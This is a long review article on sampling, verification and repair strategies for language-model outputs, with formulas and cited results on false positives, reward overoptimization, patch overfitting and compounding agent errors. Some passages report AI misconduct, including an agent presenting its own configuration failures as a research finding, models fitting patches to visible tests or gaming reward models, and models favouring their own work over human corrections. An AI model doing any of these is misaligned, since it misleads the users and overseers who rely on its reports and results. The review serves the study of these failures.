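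Part of that advantage came from spending more. For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, the results were:

| Method | Problems solved out of 60 | Cost per problem |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 46 | $0.051 |
| Critique and revision | 48 | $0.096 |
| Three answers, majority vote | 50 | $0.144 |
| Three answers, chosen by the model | 52 | $0.176 |

Revision was cheaper because the model could approve its first answer and stop. One of revision's two extra solutions replaced an empty output rather than a wrong answer. The differences are too small to say which method gives the most solutions per dollar. Across all five models, letting the model choose from sets of three answers gave 186 correct answers out of 292, and voting gave 182, a gap that chance could explain. Voting cost 12% to 21% less.

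If each attempt has enough room and software can compare the answers, the evidence leans towards drawing several. Revision makes more sense when the model can check its own answer, as with the logical formulas, or when the first attempt ran out of room.

### When models judge their own work

A majority vote among several drafts doesn't work for reports, charts and research plans, so the model has to judge for itself whether a draft needs more work. The research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on this kind of work, using tasks from its own staff. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of them met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

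A model can miss a fault in its own work. In an earlier pilot experiment described in *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

Models also tend to favour their own writing. A hiring study quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do LLMs favor outputs created by themselves?* (2025) found that models favoured résumés they had written over human ones of equal quality, with a bias of 68% to 88% across the major models. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports that the preference often grows with a model's size and ability, which could simply mean that stronger models write better. But *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) cites evidence that the bias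 persists after accounting for quality. The cause is still disputed. Models may favour text that seems familiar, or they may write in the style they rate most highly.

This bias doesn't obviously favour revising over redrawing, because the same model writes all the drafts. It matters more when a person has corrected the output. If the model then chooses between its own version and the corrected one, it may reject the correction even when the correction is better.

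## Which defects get through when many outputs are drawn and one is selected?

Drawing more outputs makes it more likely that at least one is correct. But the user receives only one, and whether it is correct also depends on the verifier that selects it.

### Coverage and selection

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured "coverage", the share of problems with at least one correct output among the samples, separately from how often a selection method picked a correct answer. When Llama 3 8B answered 128 competition maths problems, coverage rose from 82.9% with 100 samples per problem to 98.4% with 10,000. They also tested majority voting and two methods that used a scoring model to pick one answer. Over the same range, the share of problems answered correctly rose only from 40.5% to 41.4% with the method that improved most. On many problems, the correct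 answer was too rare for majority voting to select it, and the scoring model did no better.

Software tests can pick out a correct patch from many attempts, but faulty patches that pass the tests can still get through. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software issues, DeepSeek-Coder-V2 solved 15.9% with one attempt per issue and 56% with 250, when the best single-attempt system solved 43%. The 56% is coverage, the share of issues for which at least one attempt passed the benchmark's own tests. Users would get the same result only if their tests were as good and never accepted a faulty patch.

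Those tests were not fully reliable either. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the SWE-bench Lite problems had tests that could give different verdicts on the same patch. Among 122 programming contest problems, 35 had tests that rejected at least one solution the dataset listed as correct.

### What a small false-positive rate does

Let p be the chance that a draw is correct and f the false-positive rate, the chance that the verifier accepts a faulty draw. Suppose that correct outputs always pass. With p = 20% and f = 5%, 1,000 draws contain 200 correct outputs, which all pass, and 800 faulty ones, of which 40 pass. So 200 of the 240 accepted outputs, or 83%, are correct. In general, the correct share of accepted outputs is

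p / (p + (1 − p)f).

On a harder task with p = 1%, the same verifier accepts 10 correct outputs and about 50 faulty ones, so only 17% of what it accepts is correct.

Redrawing until something passes does not improve this share. After a rejection, the next draw has the same p and f as the last one. Let S be the chance that the output finally accepted is correct. Either the first draw is correct, or it is faulty and the verifier rejects it, in which case the process starts again:

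S = p + (1 − p)(1 − f)S.

Solving for S gives the formula above. More draws only make it more likely that the verifier accepts something. With p = 1% and f = 5%, the possible results are:

| Draws allowed | User gets a correct output | User gets a faulty output | Nothing passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 5% | 94% |
| 10 | 8% | 38% | 54% |
| 100 | 17% | 83% | Under 1% |

A hundred draws would contain a correct output 63% of the time, and pass@100 would be almost 100%, but the user would get a correct output only 17% of the time.

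Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, extends the formula to verifiers that also reject some correct outputs. If a correct output passes with probability t, the chance of ending up with a correct one after N draws is

(a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N), where a = tp and s = a + (1 − p)f.

The chance that the system returns a correct output is the share of accepted outputs that are correct, multiplied by the chance that at least one of the N draws is accepted. N doesn't affect the correct share. The result is the same whether the system stops at the first accepted output or draws all N and picks an accepted one at random.

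### When another draw does more harm than good

The correct share is fixed for any one task, but across a mixture of tasks it falls as the draws continue. Easy tasks tend to pass early, which leaves the hard ones, where a faulty output is more likely to be the first to pass. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, illustrate this with a model of two kinds of task, using values estimated for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. A draw is correct 87% of the time on easy tasks, which make up 58% of the total, and 13% of the time on hard ones. The tests accept a quarter of faulty programs. Those values give these results for the first three draws:

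| Draw | Tasks still without an accepted program | Correct program passes | Faulty program passes | Correct share of programs accepted on this draw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100% | 55.9% | 11.0% | 84% |
| Second | 33.1% | 8.5% | 6.1% | 58% |
| Third | 18.4% | 2.8% | 3.9% | 42% |

If a faulty program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the system should stop after two draws, even if computation is free. If it does twice as much harm, one draw is best. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) proves a related result for maths problems: among tasks that first pass only after N draws, the expected share of false positives rises with N.

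To test this on real programs, Stroebl and colleagues used the original HumanEval and MBPP tests as the verifier and the much larger HumanEval+ and MBPP+ suites to decide which programs were correct. For each model, they collected at least 200 programs per HumanEval task and 50 per MBPP task. For HumanEval, they shuffled the programs 1,000 times and calculated the average reward for stopping after each number of draws. A correct program earned 1 point, a false positive lost between 0 and 8 points, and finding no passing program scored 0.

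The best number of draws was often below ten. When a false positive carried a four-point penalty, it was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models shown. When the penalty was high enough, it was better not to use the model at all. False positives increased much more slowly for the Code Llama and Command models, so their best number of draws was much higher when the penalty was low. The researchers could not explain why.

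They also found that some weaker models could never match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many programs the models generated. Even if such a model always produced a program that passed, too many of its accepted programs were faulty.

The inspected false positives, which were incorrect programs that passed the original tests, mostly failed on inputs those tests had left out. One function was meant to return the positive numbers in a list but also turned 2.5 into 2, which tests with only whole numbers couldn't detect. Another sorted number words correctly but dropped repeats, and a third was too slow on large inputs. The false positives also followed requests about naming, comments and line length less often than the correct programs did.

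Stronger models have a smaller share of faulty programs among those accepted, but their faulty programs are harder to catch. Across 17 models on HumanEval, Iyengar found that f, the share of faulty programs that are accepted, rose with the model's ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This is consistent with Stroebl and colleagues' result about weaker models, which concerns the share of accepted programs that are faulty. For example, if a strong model is right on 90% of draws and f is 31%, about 3% of its accepted programs are faulty, compared with about 12% for a weak model that is right on 10% of draws with an f of 1.5%. A false-positive rate measured with one model therefore may not apply to its successor.

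### Do better tests solve the problem?

Larger software projects also have weak tests, though these results could be too pessimistic about modern projects because HumanEval's original tests are small. *UTBoost* (2025) found insufficient tests in 26 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. *SWE-ABS* (2026) attributes the gaps to developers writing these tests to check one particular fix rather than to tell good alternatives from bad ones.

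Coding agents can write more tests, and *SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how well current agents do this. The researchers collected 82,579 patches for 619 software issues and used each project's official tests to label them correct or incorrect. Agents then wrote their own tests for each issue, which the researchers ran on every patch.

| Model that wrote the tests | Faulty patches rejected | Correct patches accepted | Issues with no wrong verdicts |
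|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.6% | 50.2% | 9.2% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 83.7% | 62.2% | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.9% | 66.8% | 7.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.1% | 76.5% | 5.5% |

The last column is a strict standard because each issue had an average of 45 correct and 89 incorrect patches. The researchers also removed issues for which agents could easily write a test that reproduced the bug, so results may be better on ordinary issues.

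Putting the first two columns into Iyengar's formula gives a rough estimate. If 20% of an agent's patches are correct, about 52% of those that pass GPT-5.6 Sol's tests would be correct. That is far better than picking a patch at random, but nearly half of the accepted patches would still be faulty.

Some of the wrong verdicts came from unclear requirements. One issue concerned a web server that could not start when its default setting listed several network addresses. The issue description did not specify the order of the addresses or whether an empty setting should cause an error. GPT-5.6 Sol's test ignored the order, which the official tests checked, so it accepted a patch labelled incorrect. The test also required an error for an empty setting, so it rejected a patch labelled correct.

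Rejecting correct outputs does the most harm when there are few draws. In Iyengar's analysis of a software agent, a model estimated the chance that each patch was correct, and the system discarded patches rated below 50%. With one attempt per issue, this reduced the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the agent had no other patch to offer when the system discarded a correct one. Strict filtering became worthwhile at about four attempts.

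A common automatic check in maths compares only the final answer. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people read the working behind answers that passed this check. They found skipped steps, unjustified assumptions and calculation errors that happened not to change the result. Drawing more solutions did not close the gap between automatic and human marking, and the share of flawed solutions was higher on harder problems. These flaws matter little to a user who wants only a number, but much more to one who plans to rely on the argument.

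### Picking the highest score

Many outputs, such as essays and chat replies, have no pass or fail test. Systems often use best-of-n for these, drawing n outputs, scoring each with a reward model, and keeping the highest-scoring one. Developers usually train the reward model on pairs of outputs in which someone has marked the better one.

A score combines real quality with some error. Even if the errors average out across all outputs, they don't average out for the winner, because an overrated output is more likely to come first. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the simplest case, in which quality X and error Z are independent and normally distributed. If an output scores a certain amount above average, the expected share of that lead which reflects real quality is

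Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)),

where Var is the variance, a measure of spread. If quality and error vary equally, half of the winner's lead is error. In this simple case, real quality still rises with n, only more slowly than the score.

In their experiments, quality eventually fell. To avoid paying people to judge huge numbers of outputs, they used a model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard of quality. They then trained smaller scoring models on its preferences and drew up to 60,000 outputs per request. As n grew, the gold score of the selected outputs rose, peaked and then declined, approximately following

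R = d(α − βd), with d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n).

Here R is the gain in gold score, and d measures how far selection has moved the outputs away from what the model usually writes. The constants α and β depend on the scoring model, and the peak is at d = α/(2β). d grows slowly with the number of draws, from 2.4 at 1,000 to 3.2 at 60,000. The fall in quality means the scoring model's errors were not simple random noise. One likely cause is that scoring models are less accurate on unusual outputs, which a large sample is more likely to contain.

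More training data raises the peak only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, up to 8,192 draws, and between 600 and 300,000 training comparisons. The best achievable gain grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Neither experiment used human judgements as the standard, so the exact curves may differ for outputs that people rate.

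Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved that the quality of the output best-of-n selects can fall once n passes a threshold, even if the scoring model is accurate on typical outputs. They proposed a method that limits how strongly a high score can favour a rare output, and proved that extra draws do not make its results worse. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, instead measured how often the selected output beats an ordinary one. By that measure, best-of-n is already optimal if n is well chosen, although too many draws can still do harm. They also give a simple variant that removes this risk.

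Choosing how many outputs to draw is hard. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that stronger selection can make quality rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall from the start. Only a check against real quality can show which is happening.

Penalising unusual outputs is a remedy that has worked in experiments. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, trained a small network to predict the scoring model's internal activity on typical answers to school maths problems. The network predicts poorly when an answer is unlike those it was trained on, so the system subtracts the prediction error from the answer's score. The table shows accuracy for a 3-billion-parameter model on school maths (GSM8K) and on the mixed reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard.

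| How the system picks an answer | GSM8K, best n | GSM8K, n = 512 | BIG-Bench Hard, best n | BIG-Bench Hard, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score | 79.3% | 71.5% | 17.3% | 1.7% |
| Score minus penalty | 82.6% | 81.1% | 18.5% | 11.0% |
| Lowest penalty, ignoring the score | 81.3% | 80.3% | 22.9% | 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the loss on GSM8K. On BIG-Bench Hard, the best policy was to ignore the scoring model and pick the most typical answer. That result is stronger evidence against this scoring model than for choosing typical answers in general, since a rare answer is sometimes the only correct one.

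### Faults that fresh draws share

All the outputs drawn for a request come from one model, so they can repeat the same misreading, and tests based on that misreading will accept them.

Engineers once hoped to avoid shared faults through N-version programming, in which separate teams write the same program and the system takes the majority answer. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested the idea in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification, and the researchers ran each program on a million inputs. Most of the programs were very reliable, but at least two failed on 1,255 of the inputs, and eight failed on two of them. Independent failures would have coincided far less often. The students had worked separately but still made mistakes on the same difficult cases.

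Different language models also tend to fail on the same problems. On 128 maths problems, Iyengar found a correlation of 0.80 between the success rates of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 7B. On 38 of those problems, each model succeeded less than 5% of the time. Dividing the draws between the two models raised the success rate by 1.6 points, compared with about 5 if their failures had been independent. In SWE-bench Verified, 175 software agents all failed to resolve the same 26 of the 500 issues, though faulty tests may explain some of those failures.

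Verifiers also share blind spots, so adding more judges is worthwhile only if they tend to make different mistakes. In the same study, a third of the 11,015 wrong maths answers were each accepted by at least six of eight AI judges. Taking a majority of nine judge calls instead of using one brought almost no benefit, since it raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4% and of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. On graduate-level science questions, where the judges' errors overlapped less, nine calls raised the success rate by up to 4.8 points.

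### What proof checkers change

If f is zero, everything the verifier accepts is correct, however small p is. A smaller p only increases the computation needed to find a correct output. Proof checkers such as Lean, which verify every step of a proof, come close to an f of zero. Barring a bug in the checker, a flawed proof can't pass, so the system can keep drawing without accumulating false positives.

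Brown and colleagues used Lean in this way on 130 maths problems written in its formal language. Whenever the draws for a problem included a correct proof, Lean could pick it out, so higher coverage meant more problems solved. Proofs about software take much more work than tests, which is one reason most programs have no proofs.

A proof about a program covers only the property it states. The faulty `total` function, which leaves out the last number, never causes a memory error, so it could pass a check for memory errors alone. To rule out the bug, the specification would have to state that `total(n)` equals n(n + 1)/2 for every whole number n from zero up. Neither the original function nor the version that returns `s + 5` to satisfy a single test can be proved to meet that specification.

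Someone still has to write the specification, and turning an informal request into a formal statement is difficult. If the specification is wrong, the checker will accept programs that meet it but do the wrong thing, and drawing more programs will not reveal the mistake.

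## What defects does repeated repair leave behind?

In a repair loop, a model usually sees the failing test and keeps changing the program until the test passes. Compared with blind resampling, this makes it easier to pass the test without fixing the program. Faults can also build up from one repair to the next.

### Four poor fixes for one bug

Suppose a website stores customers' ratings as text, such as "4,5", and reads them with three short functions:

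```python
def load(text):
    return [int(x) for x in text.split(",")]

def average(text):
    ratings = load(text)
    return sum(ratings) / len(ratings)

def best(text):
    return max(load(text))
```

A test shows that `average("4,5,")` crashes when it should return 4.5. The final comma leaves an empty piece of text, which `load` can't turn into a number. Each of these repairs passes the test:

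| Repair | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| Return 4.5 whenever the text is exactly "4,5," | It fits only the visible test, so `average("3,4,")` still crashes. |
| Remove a final comma inside `average` | It treats a symptom. The cause is in `load`, so `best("4,5,")` still crashes. |
| Make `load` skip any piece that isn't made up entirely of digits | It breaks something untested. `average("4, 5")` used to return 4.5 and now returns 4, because the space makes `load` skip the 5. |
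| Add a branch to `average` for each odd input that users report, then copy the branches into `best` | Every reported input works, but the same logic sits in two places, and the next programmer has to understand and update both. |

A better repair adds `if x.strip()` inside the brackets in `load`, which skips only the blank pieces. More tests could expose any of the first three faults. The fourth is harder to detect because the program gives the right answers.

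### Overfitting before language models

The first problem, overfitting, appeared early in automated program repair, a field older than today's language models. Tools such as GenProg and TrpAutoRepair delete statements or copy them from elsewhere in the same program, then run the tests to see whether the change worked. A patch overfits if it passes all the tests available during repair but fails others.

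*Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) tested repair tools on 778 faulty versions of six small C programs that students had submitted as homework. The tools could use the instructor's tests. The researchers then judged the patches with a separate set of tests, mostly generated by software to cover every branch of a correct solution. Each tool patched more than half of the faulty programs, but the median patch passed only 75% of the separate tests.

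Programs that were already mostly right often came out of TrpAutoRepair worse, because they had more working behaviour to lose. Shrinking the patches afterwards didn't reduce overfitting, so smaller patches aren't necessarily more reliable. Students also overfitted when they fixed their own programs, and the tools did no worse than the students. The experiment did not include programs rewritten from scratch.

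Other early results were worse. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) cites one study in which 73% to 81% of patches overfitted, and another in which 92% to 98% of patches from three repair techniques did. Those tools did not understand what a program was for. A language model can read the request as well as the tests, so these rates are weak evidence of how often its patches overfit.

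### Recent patches that pass and are still wrong

Current rates are lower but still substantial. *SWE-ABS* re-examined 11,041 patches from the top 30 systems on SWE-bench Verified, all of which had passed the benchmark's tests. Its stronger tests rejected 2,184 of them, about one in five. The leading system's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%.

One case involves Django, a framework for building websites. The task was to pass a database password to another program through a setting that accepts only text. The original test used a text password, so 25 patches passed even though they didn't convert other types, such as numbers, to text. All 25 failed the stronger test, which used a password that wasn't text.

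To build such tests, the researchers first had a model write tests for code that was near the developers' fix but that the existing tests never ran. The model then wrote plausible but wrong patches that passed, and added tests to reject them. Some of the 2,184 rejections may be mistaken, since tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* describes this problem in tests taken from a project's history. *SWE-ABS* tried to limit it by loosening tests that rejected patches its models judged equivalent to the developers' fix.

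Regressions can go unnoticed simply because existing tests are not run. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) found that the benchmark's checks skipped test files that the developers' fix had not modified. A patch could therefore break behaviour that the project already had tests for and still count as a success.

Maintainers may reject a patch even if it passes its tests. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four open-source maintainers reviewed 296 patches by five AI models without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. Nearly all the patches had passed the benchmark's tests. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the passing patches, even after an adjustment for their inconsistency (they accepted only 68% of human patches that the projects had actually merged). Their reasons included poor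 code quality, damage to other code and failure to fix the issue. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better.

These audits evaluate finished patches, regardless of whether the agent wrote them in one attempt or revised them many times. They show how much passing tests can miss, but not whether repair leaves more of these faults than regeneration does. METR's agents had no chance to respond to a reviewer, yet their patches still had these faults.

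### Security over ten rounds of changes

Measuring the effect of repeated revision requires following the same code from round to round. In *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation*, Shukla, Joshi and Syed (2025) started with ten pieces of C and Java code that expert reviewers and automatic scanners had found free of security flaws. GPT-4o revised each piece ten times under each of four kinds of instruction, with each revision becoming the input for the next. Nobody corrected the code between rounds, and the model received no test results.

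Early versions averaged 2.1 flaws, rising to 4.7 in rounds three to seven and 6.2 in the last three rounds. In one series, the model was asked to make a memory-handling function faster. It removed a safety check in the first round, and by the seventh it had written its own memory system, which could use memory after releasing it.

The number of flaws depended on the kind of instruction. Requests for new features led to 158 distinct flaws, requests for speed to 124, vague requests to "improve" the code to 67, and requests for better security to 38. Only the security requests resemble repair, and just 27% of those rounds improved security overall, most of them among the first three rounds.

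The design exaggerates the harm from repair. The code started with no known flaws, so the number of flaws could only rise, and most of the instructions asked for something other than a fix. Longer code also has more places for flaws to occur. Shukla and colleagues did not ask the model to rewrite any of the programs from scratch, so the experiment shows harm from unchecked revision but not whether a new version would have been safer. *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026) reports that in a separate experiment with GPT-4o, security got worse in 28.6% of cases even when the instructions explicitly asked the model to strengthen it.

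### Code that gets harder to change

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models for the fourth kind of defect. An agent writes a program to meet an initial specification, then extends its own code as new requirements arrive. The benchmark has 36 problems with 196 stages, or checkpoints, in total. At each checkpoint, the agent sees its existing code but not the tests or its earlier conversation.

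Two measures track the code's quality. Verbosity is the share of lines that are duplicated or match known wasteful patterns. Erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most tangled functions. To calculate it, the researchers give each function a weight:

weight = C × √L,

where L is the number of lines and C is the cyclomatic complexity, which counts the independent paths through the function. Erosion is the combined weight of all functions with C above 10, divided by the weight of all functions.

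Suppose a program has one 100-line function of complexity 16 and four 25-line functions of complexity 4. Each function's weight is its complexity times the square root of its length, so the large function weighs 16 × 10 = 160 and the small ones weigh 4 × 5 = 20 each. Erosion is the large function's share of the total weight, 160/240, or 67%. Erosion averaged 68% in the agents' code, compared with 34% in 473 Python projects written mainly by people.

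Erosion rose in 77% of the agents' runs, and verbosity rose in 75.5%. In one run by Claude Opus 4.7, a program's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 over eight checkpoints. The model gave each of seven command-line options its own pair of nearly identical branches, much like the fourth repair of the ratings functions. Erosion also rose in 53% of the human projects, but more slowly. The speeds are only roughly comparable, because a checkpoint and a step in a project's history may involve very different amounts of work.

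Faults in earlier features also lowered the agents' pass rates. The best model, GPT-5.5, passed all tests for the newest requirements at 28.1% of checkpoints, but only 14.8% when tests from earlier checkpoints counted too. The gap includes features that later changes broke and features that never worked.

Telling the models to avoid wasteful code lowered GPT-5.5's average erosion from 0.49 to 0.21, but also lowered its share of fully passed checkpoints from 14.8% to 9.2%. In most cases the code still got worse from one checkpoint to the next.

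The agents were adding features rather than fixing bugs, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about repair. It also didn't test having an agent rewrite the program from scratch for the latest specification. A program that does more is usually more complex, so some of the rise would probably have appeared in a rewrite too.

### Repair with tests after every round

Results are better when the system checks each repair. Cheng (2026), in *Detect-Repair-Verify for LLM-Generated Code*, used AI-written teaching websites that worked but had security holes. In each round, a model described a hole and wrote a patch. The system then ran functional tests, to see whether the site still worked, and exploit tests, which tried to attack it. A repair succeeded only if it passed both, and the model had up to four rounds. The comparison condition was a single round of repair. These totals come from Cheng's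 individual results:

| What the model had to repair | Model | Succeeded in one round | Succeeded within four rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A whole website | ChatGPT-5 | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| The code for one requirement | ChatGPT-5 | 9 of 15 | 13 of 15 |
| One vulnerability in specified files | ChatGPT-5 | 17 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| One vulnerability in specified files | GLM-5 | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 |

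Six of the 15 requirement-level repairs failed in the first round. In three of those, the patch stopped the attacks but broke the site. A system that ran only the exploit tests would have accepted all three, because attacks also fail on a page that no longer works. The functional tests caught the damage, but two of the three sites were still broken after four rounds.

Smaller repairs did better, but not necessarily because they were smaller. When the model repaired specified files, its prompt included the exploit test later used to judge the repair, so some of those patches may block that one attack but miss a variation of it. Cheng also notes that models working on a larger scope are more likely to treat symptoms. There are too few whole-website results to estimate a success rate, and one of the two successes is doubtful because its exploit tests recorded errors.

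Cheng did not test freshly generated websites or fresh patches with the same number of attempts, so the later successes don't show that building on a failed repair was the best use of the extra rounds.

### What a fresh version can lose

People who favour repair usually reply that working software contains behaviour nobody wrote down. For example, `load` accepts "4, 5" because Python's `int` happens to ignore spaces. Users may depend on that, but no test checks for it, and a model that rewrites `load` from the request might leave it out. A small patch usually keeps such behaviour, unless the model also rewrites the surrounding code.

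Fresh code also has faults. In *SlopCodeBench*, agents passed the core tests only 64.6% of the time at the start of the problems, when all the code was new. Shukla and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which about 40% of the programs written by GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, had security vulnerabilities.

How far this favours repair depends on the number of patches. Suppose a program does 15 untested things correctly. If a complete rewrite gets each one right 95% of the time, it keeps all 15 with a probability of 0.95^15, or 46%. If a patch leaves all 15 intact 85% of the time, one patch is much safer than a rewrite, but after five patches the probability falls to 0.85^5, or 44%. These figures are invented, and the experiments don't provide real ones. The argument for repair is also much weaker for a first draft, because nobody depends on it yet.

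### Which safeguards catch which defects

| Safeguard | Defect it addresses | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that the repairing model never sees | Patches that fit the visible tests or treat a symptom | Inputs that the hidden tests also leave out |
| Rerunning all earlier tests after each round | Damage to behaviour that used to work | Behaviour that nobody has tested |
| Security scans and exploit tests | New or remaining security holes | Broken features, unknown kinds of attack |
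| Keeping the best version so far | Later rounds that undo earlier progress | Anything the score doesn't measure |

Hidden tests are the best-supported way to detect bad patches. Both Smith and colleagues and *SWE-ABS* used them to find faults that the original tests had missed. But if the system shows the model a hidden test that failed and asks for another repair, the model can fit the patch to that test too, and the test is no longer a reliable check.

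Adding tests to the repair loop has had more mixed results. Smith and colleagues found that repair tools produced better patches when given more of the instructor's tests, but that software-generated tests guided the tools less well than the instructor's did. *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017) found that on 224 Java bugs, generated tests often changed the patch but did not turn incorrect patches into correct ones. Today's models write better tests, but *SWEPatchTest* showed that these still reject many correct patches.

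Regression tests clearly helped in Cheng's experiment, where they exposed sites that a repair had broken. If a project has few tests, a system can run the old and new programs on the same inputs and flag any difference. This would catch the change to `average("4, 5")` as long as one of the inputs contained a space, even if nobody had thought to test for spaces. Someone still has to decide which differences the repair was supposed to make.

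*How Well Do Large Language Models Serve as End-to-End Secure Code* found that models were poor at repairing their own insecure code in a single round. A tool that combined repeated repair with program analysis raised the success rate to between 65.9% and 85.5%. The gain could come from the analysis, the extra rounds or both.

The case for keeping the best version rests mostly on logic. The latest version can be broken even if an earlier one worked, as happened in some of the loops that Wang-Lin and colleagues studied. Saving earlier versions takes almost no effort, but choosing among them requires a reliable check, which those loops lacked. Shukla and colleagues recommend at most three rounds without human review. Flaw counts in their study rose after the third round, but they did not test the limit or the effect of a review.

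None of these checks stops code from becoming harder to understand. A system could track a measure like erosion and keep the simplest version that passes every test. It could also have a model rewrite a tangled program from its current specification and run all the accumulated tests on the result. *SlopCodeBench* would be well suited to trying that, since it already carries its tests forward from one checkpoint to the next.

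## How do errors build up over a long agent run?

An agent may take hundreds of steps on one task, and each step builds on the ones before it. In the simplest model, every step has the same chance p of being correct, the steps are independent, and a single error ruins the result. A run of n steps then succeeds with probability p^n. If p is 0.99 and n is 100, the chance of success is 37%.

Checking every step helps a great deal. Suppose a check catches 90% of errors and never rejects a correct step, and the agent redraws each rejected step until one passes. The formula for redrawing until a verifier accepts something gives the chance that an accepted step is correct:

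0.99 / (0.99 + 0.01 × 0.1) ≈ 0.999

With the check, the chance of success over 100 steps rises to about 90%, and the agent has to generate only about 1% more steps. The chance of success still falls as the run gets longer. At 1,000 steps it is 36%, about what it was at 100 steps without the check.

### What the simple model leaves out

In a real run, some steps are harder than others. If 98 of the 100 steps never fail and the other two fail half the time, the average step is still 99% reliable, but the run succeeds only 25% of the time. As with whole outputs, redrawing helps least on the hardest steps, where an accepted version is most likely to be wrong.

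Real checks also raise false alarms. If the check rejected 5% of correct steps at random, the agent would generate about 5% more steps and its chance of success would barely change. A faulty test that always rejects the correct version of one step is much worse, because the agent can then get past that step only with a wrong version.

An agent can also recover from some errors. If it writes a faulty program, it can run it, see it crash and fix it, so the simple model can be too pessimistic. But the model can also be too optimistic, because earlier errors can make later ones more likely.

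### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) tested whether p stays constant, using a task that needs no planning. The prompt listed common five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total.

Five of the seven models, which ranged from 4 to 32 billion parameters, did the first addition almost perfectly. Yet even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without a mistake. That means its accuracy over those turns averaged about 95% or lower, so it got worse as it went along.

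The prompt was growing longer and filling up with the model's own errors. To separate these two causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted an answer as correct if it added the new number properly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong.

When the history had no errors, larger models were more accurate, and those with more than 200 billion parameters were close to perfect. But accuracy fell steadily as the share of errors in the history rose, even for the largest models. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. Their explanation is that models are trained to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of errors is likely to continue with another error. Self-conditioning resembles anchoring on a failed program, but the model makes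 new mistakes instead of repeating an old one.

Telling the models to check their answers did not fully solve the problem, but deleting earlier turns from the prompt reduced it. Letting Qwen3 models think before answering also helped. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have made them less likely to continue whatever text they are given. The software also removed their earlier reasoning from the prompt, and their new reasoning did not refer back to previous answers. This test covered only one family of reasoning models, on a very simple task.

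### Conversations that take a wrong turn

A model can also go wrong early by guessing what the user wants. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split each of 600 complete instructions into pieces. A second model played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. In one maths problem, the user first asks how long Jay needs to get ready for a snowball fight, and only later adds that Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, wants 60, and loses two to melting every 15 minutes.

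Across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores were 39% lower on average when the information came piece by piece. When the same pieces arrived together in one message, the models kept about 95% of their original score, so rewording the task explains little of the drop. The models tended to offer a complete answer too soon, filling the gaps with assumptions, and then rely on that answer as more details came in.

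Laban and colleagues also tried repeating the information for two models on four of the tasks. The table shows the average share of tasks solved.

| How the model received the information | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original instruction in one message | 86.8% | 93.0% |
| All the pieces in one message | 84.4% | 90.9% |
| One piece at a time, then all of them again at the end | 66.5% | 76.6% |
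| One piece at a time, with earlier pieces repeated in each message | 61.8% | 65.3% |
| One piece at a time | 50.4% | 59.1% |

GPT-4o scored 14 points lower when all the information was restated at the end of a conversation than when it received the same pieces in a fresh message. It did worse even though the conversation gave it extra chances, ending as soon as any answer was correct. The earlier turns hurt its performance, and restating everything did not undo the damage.

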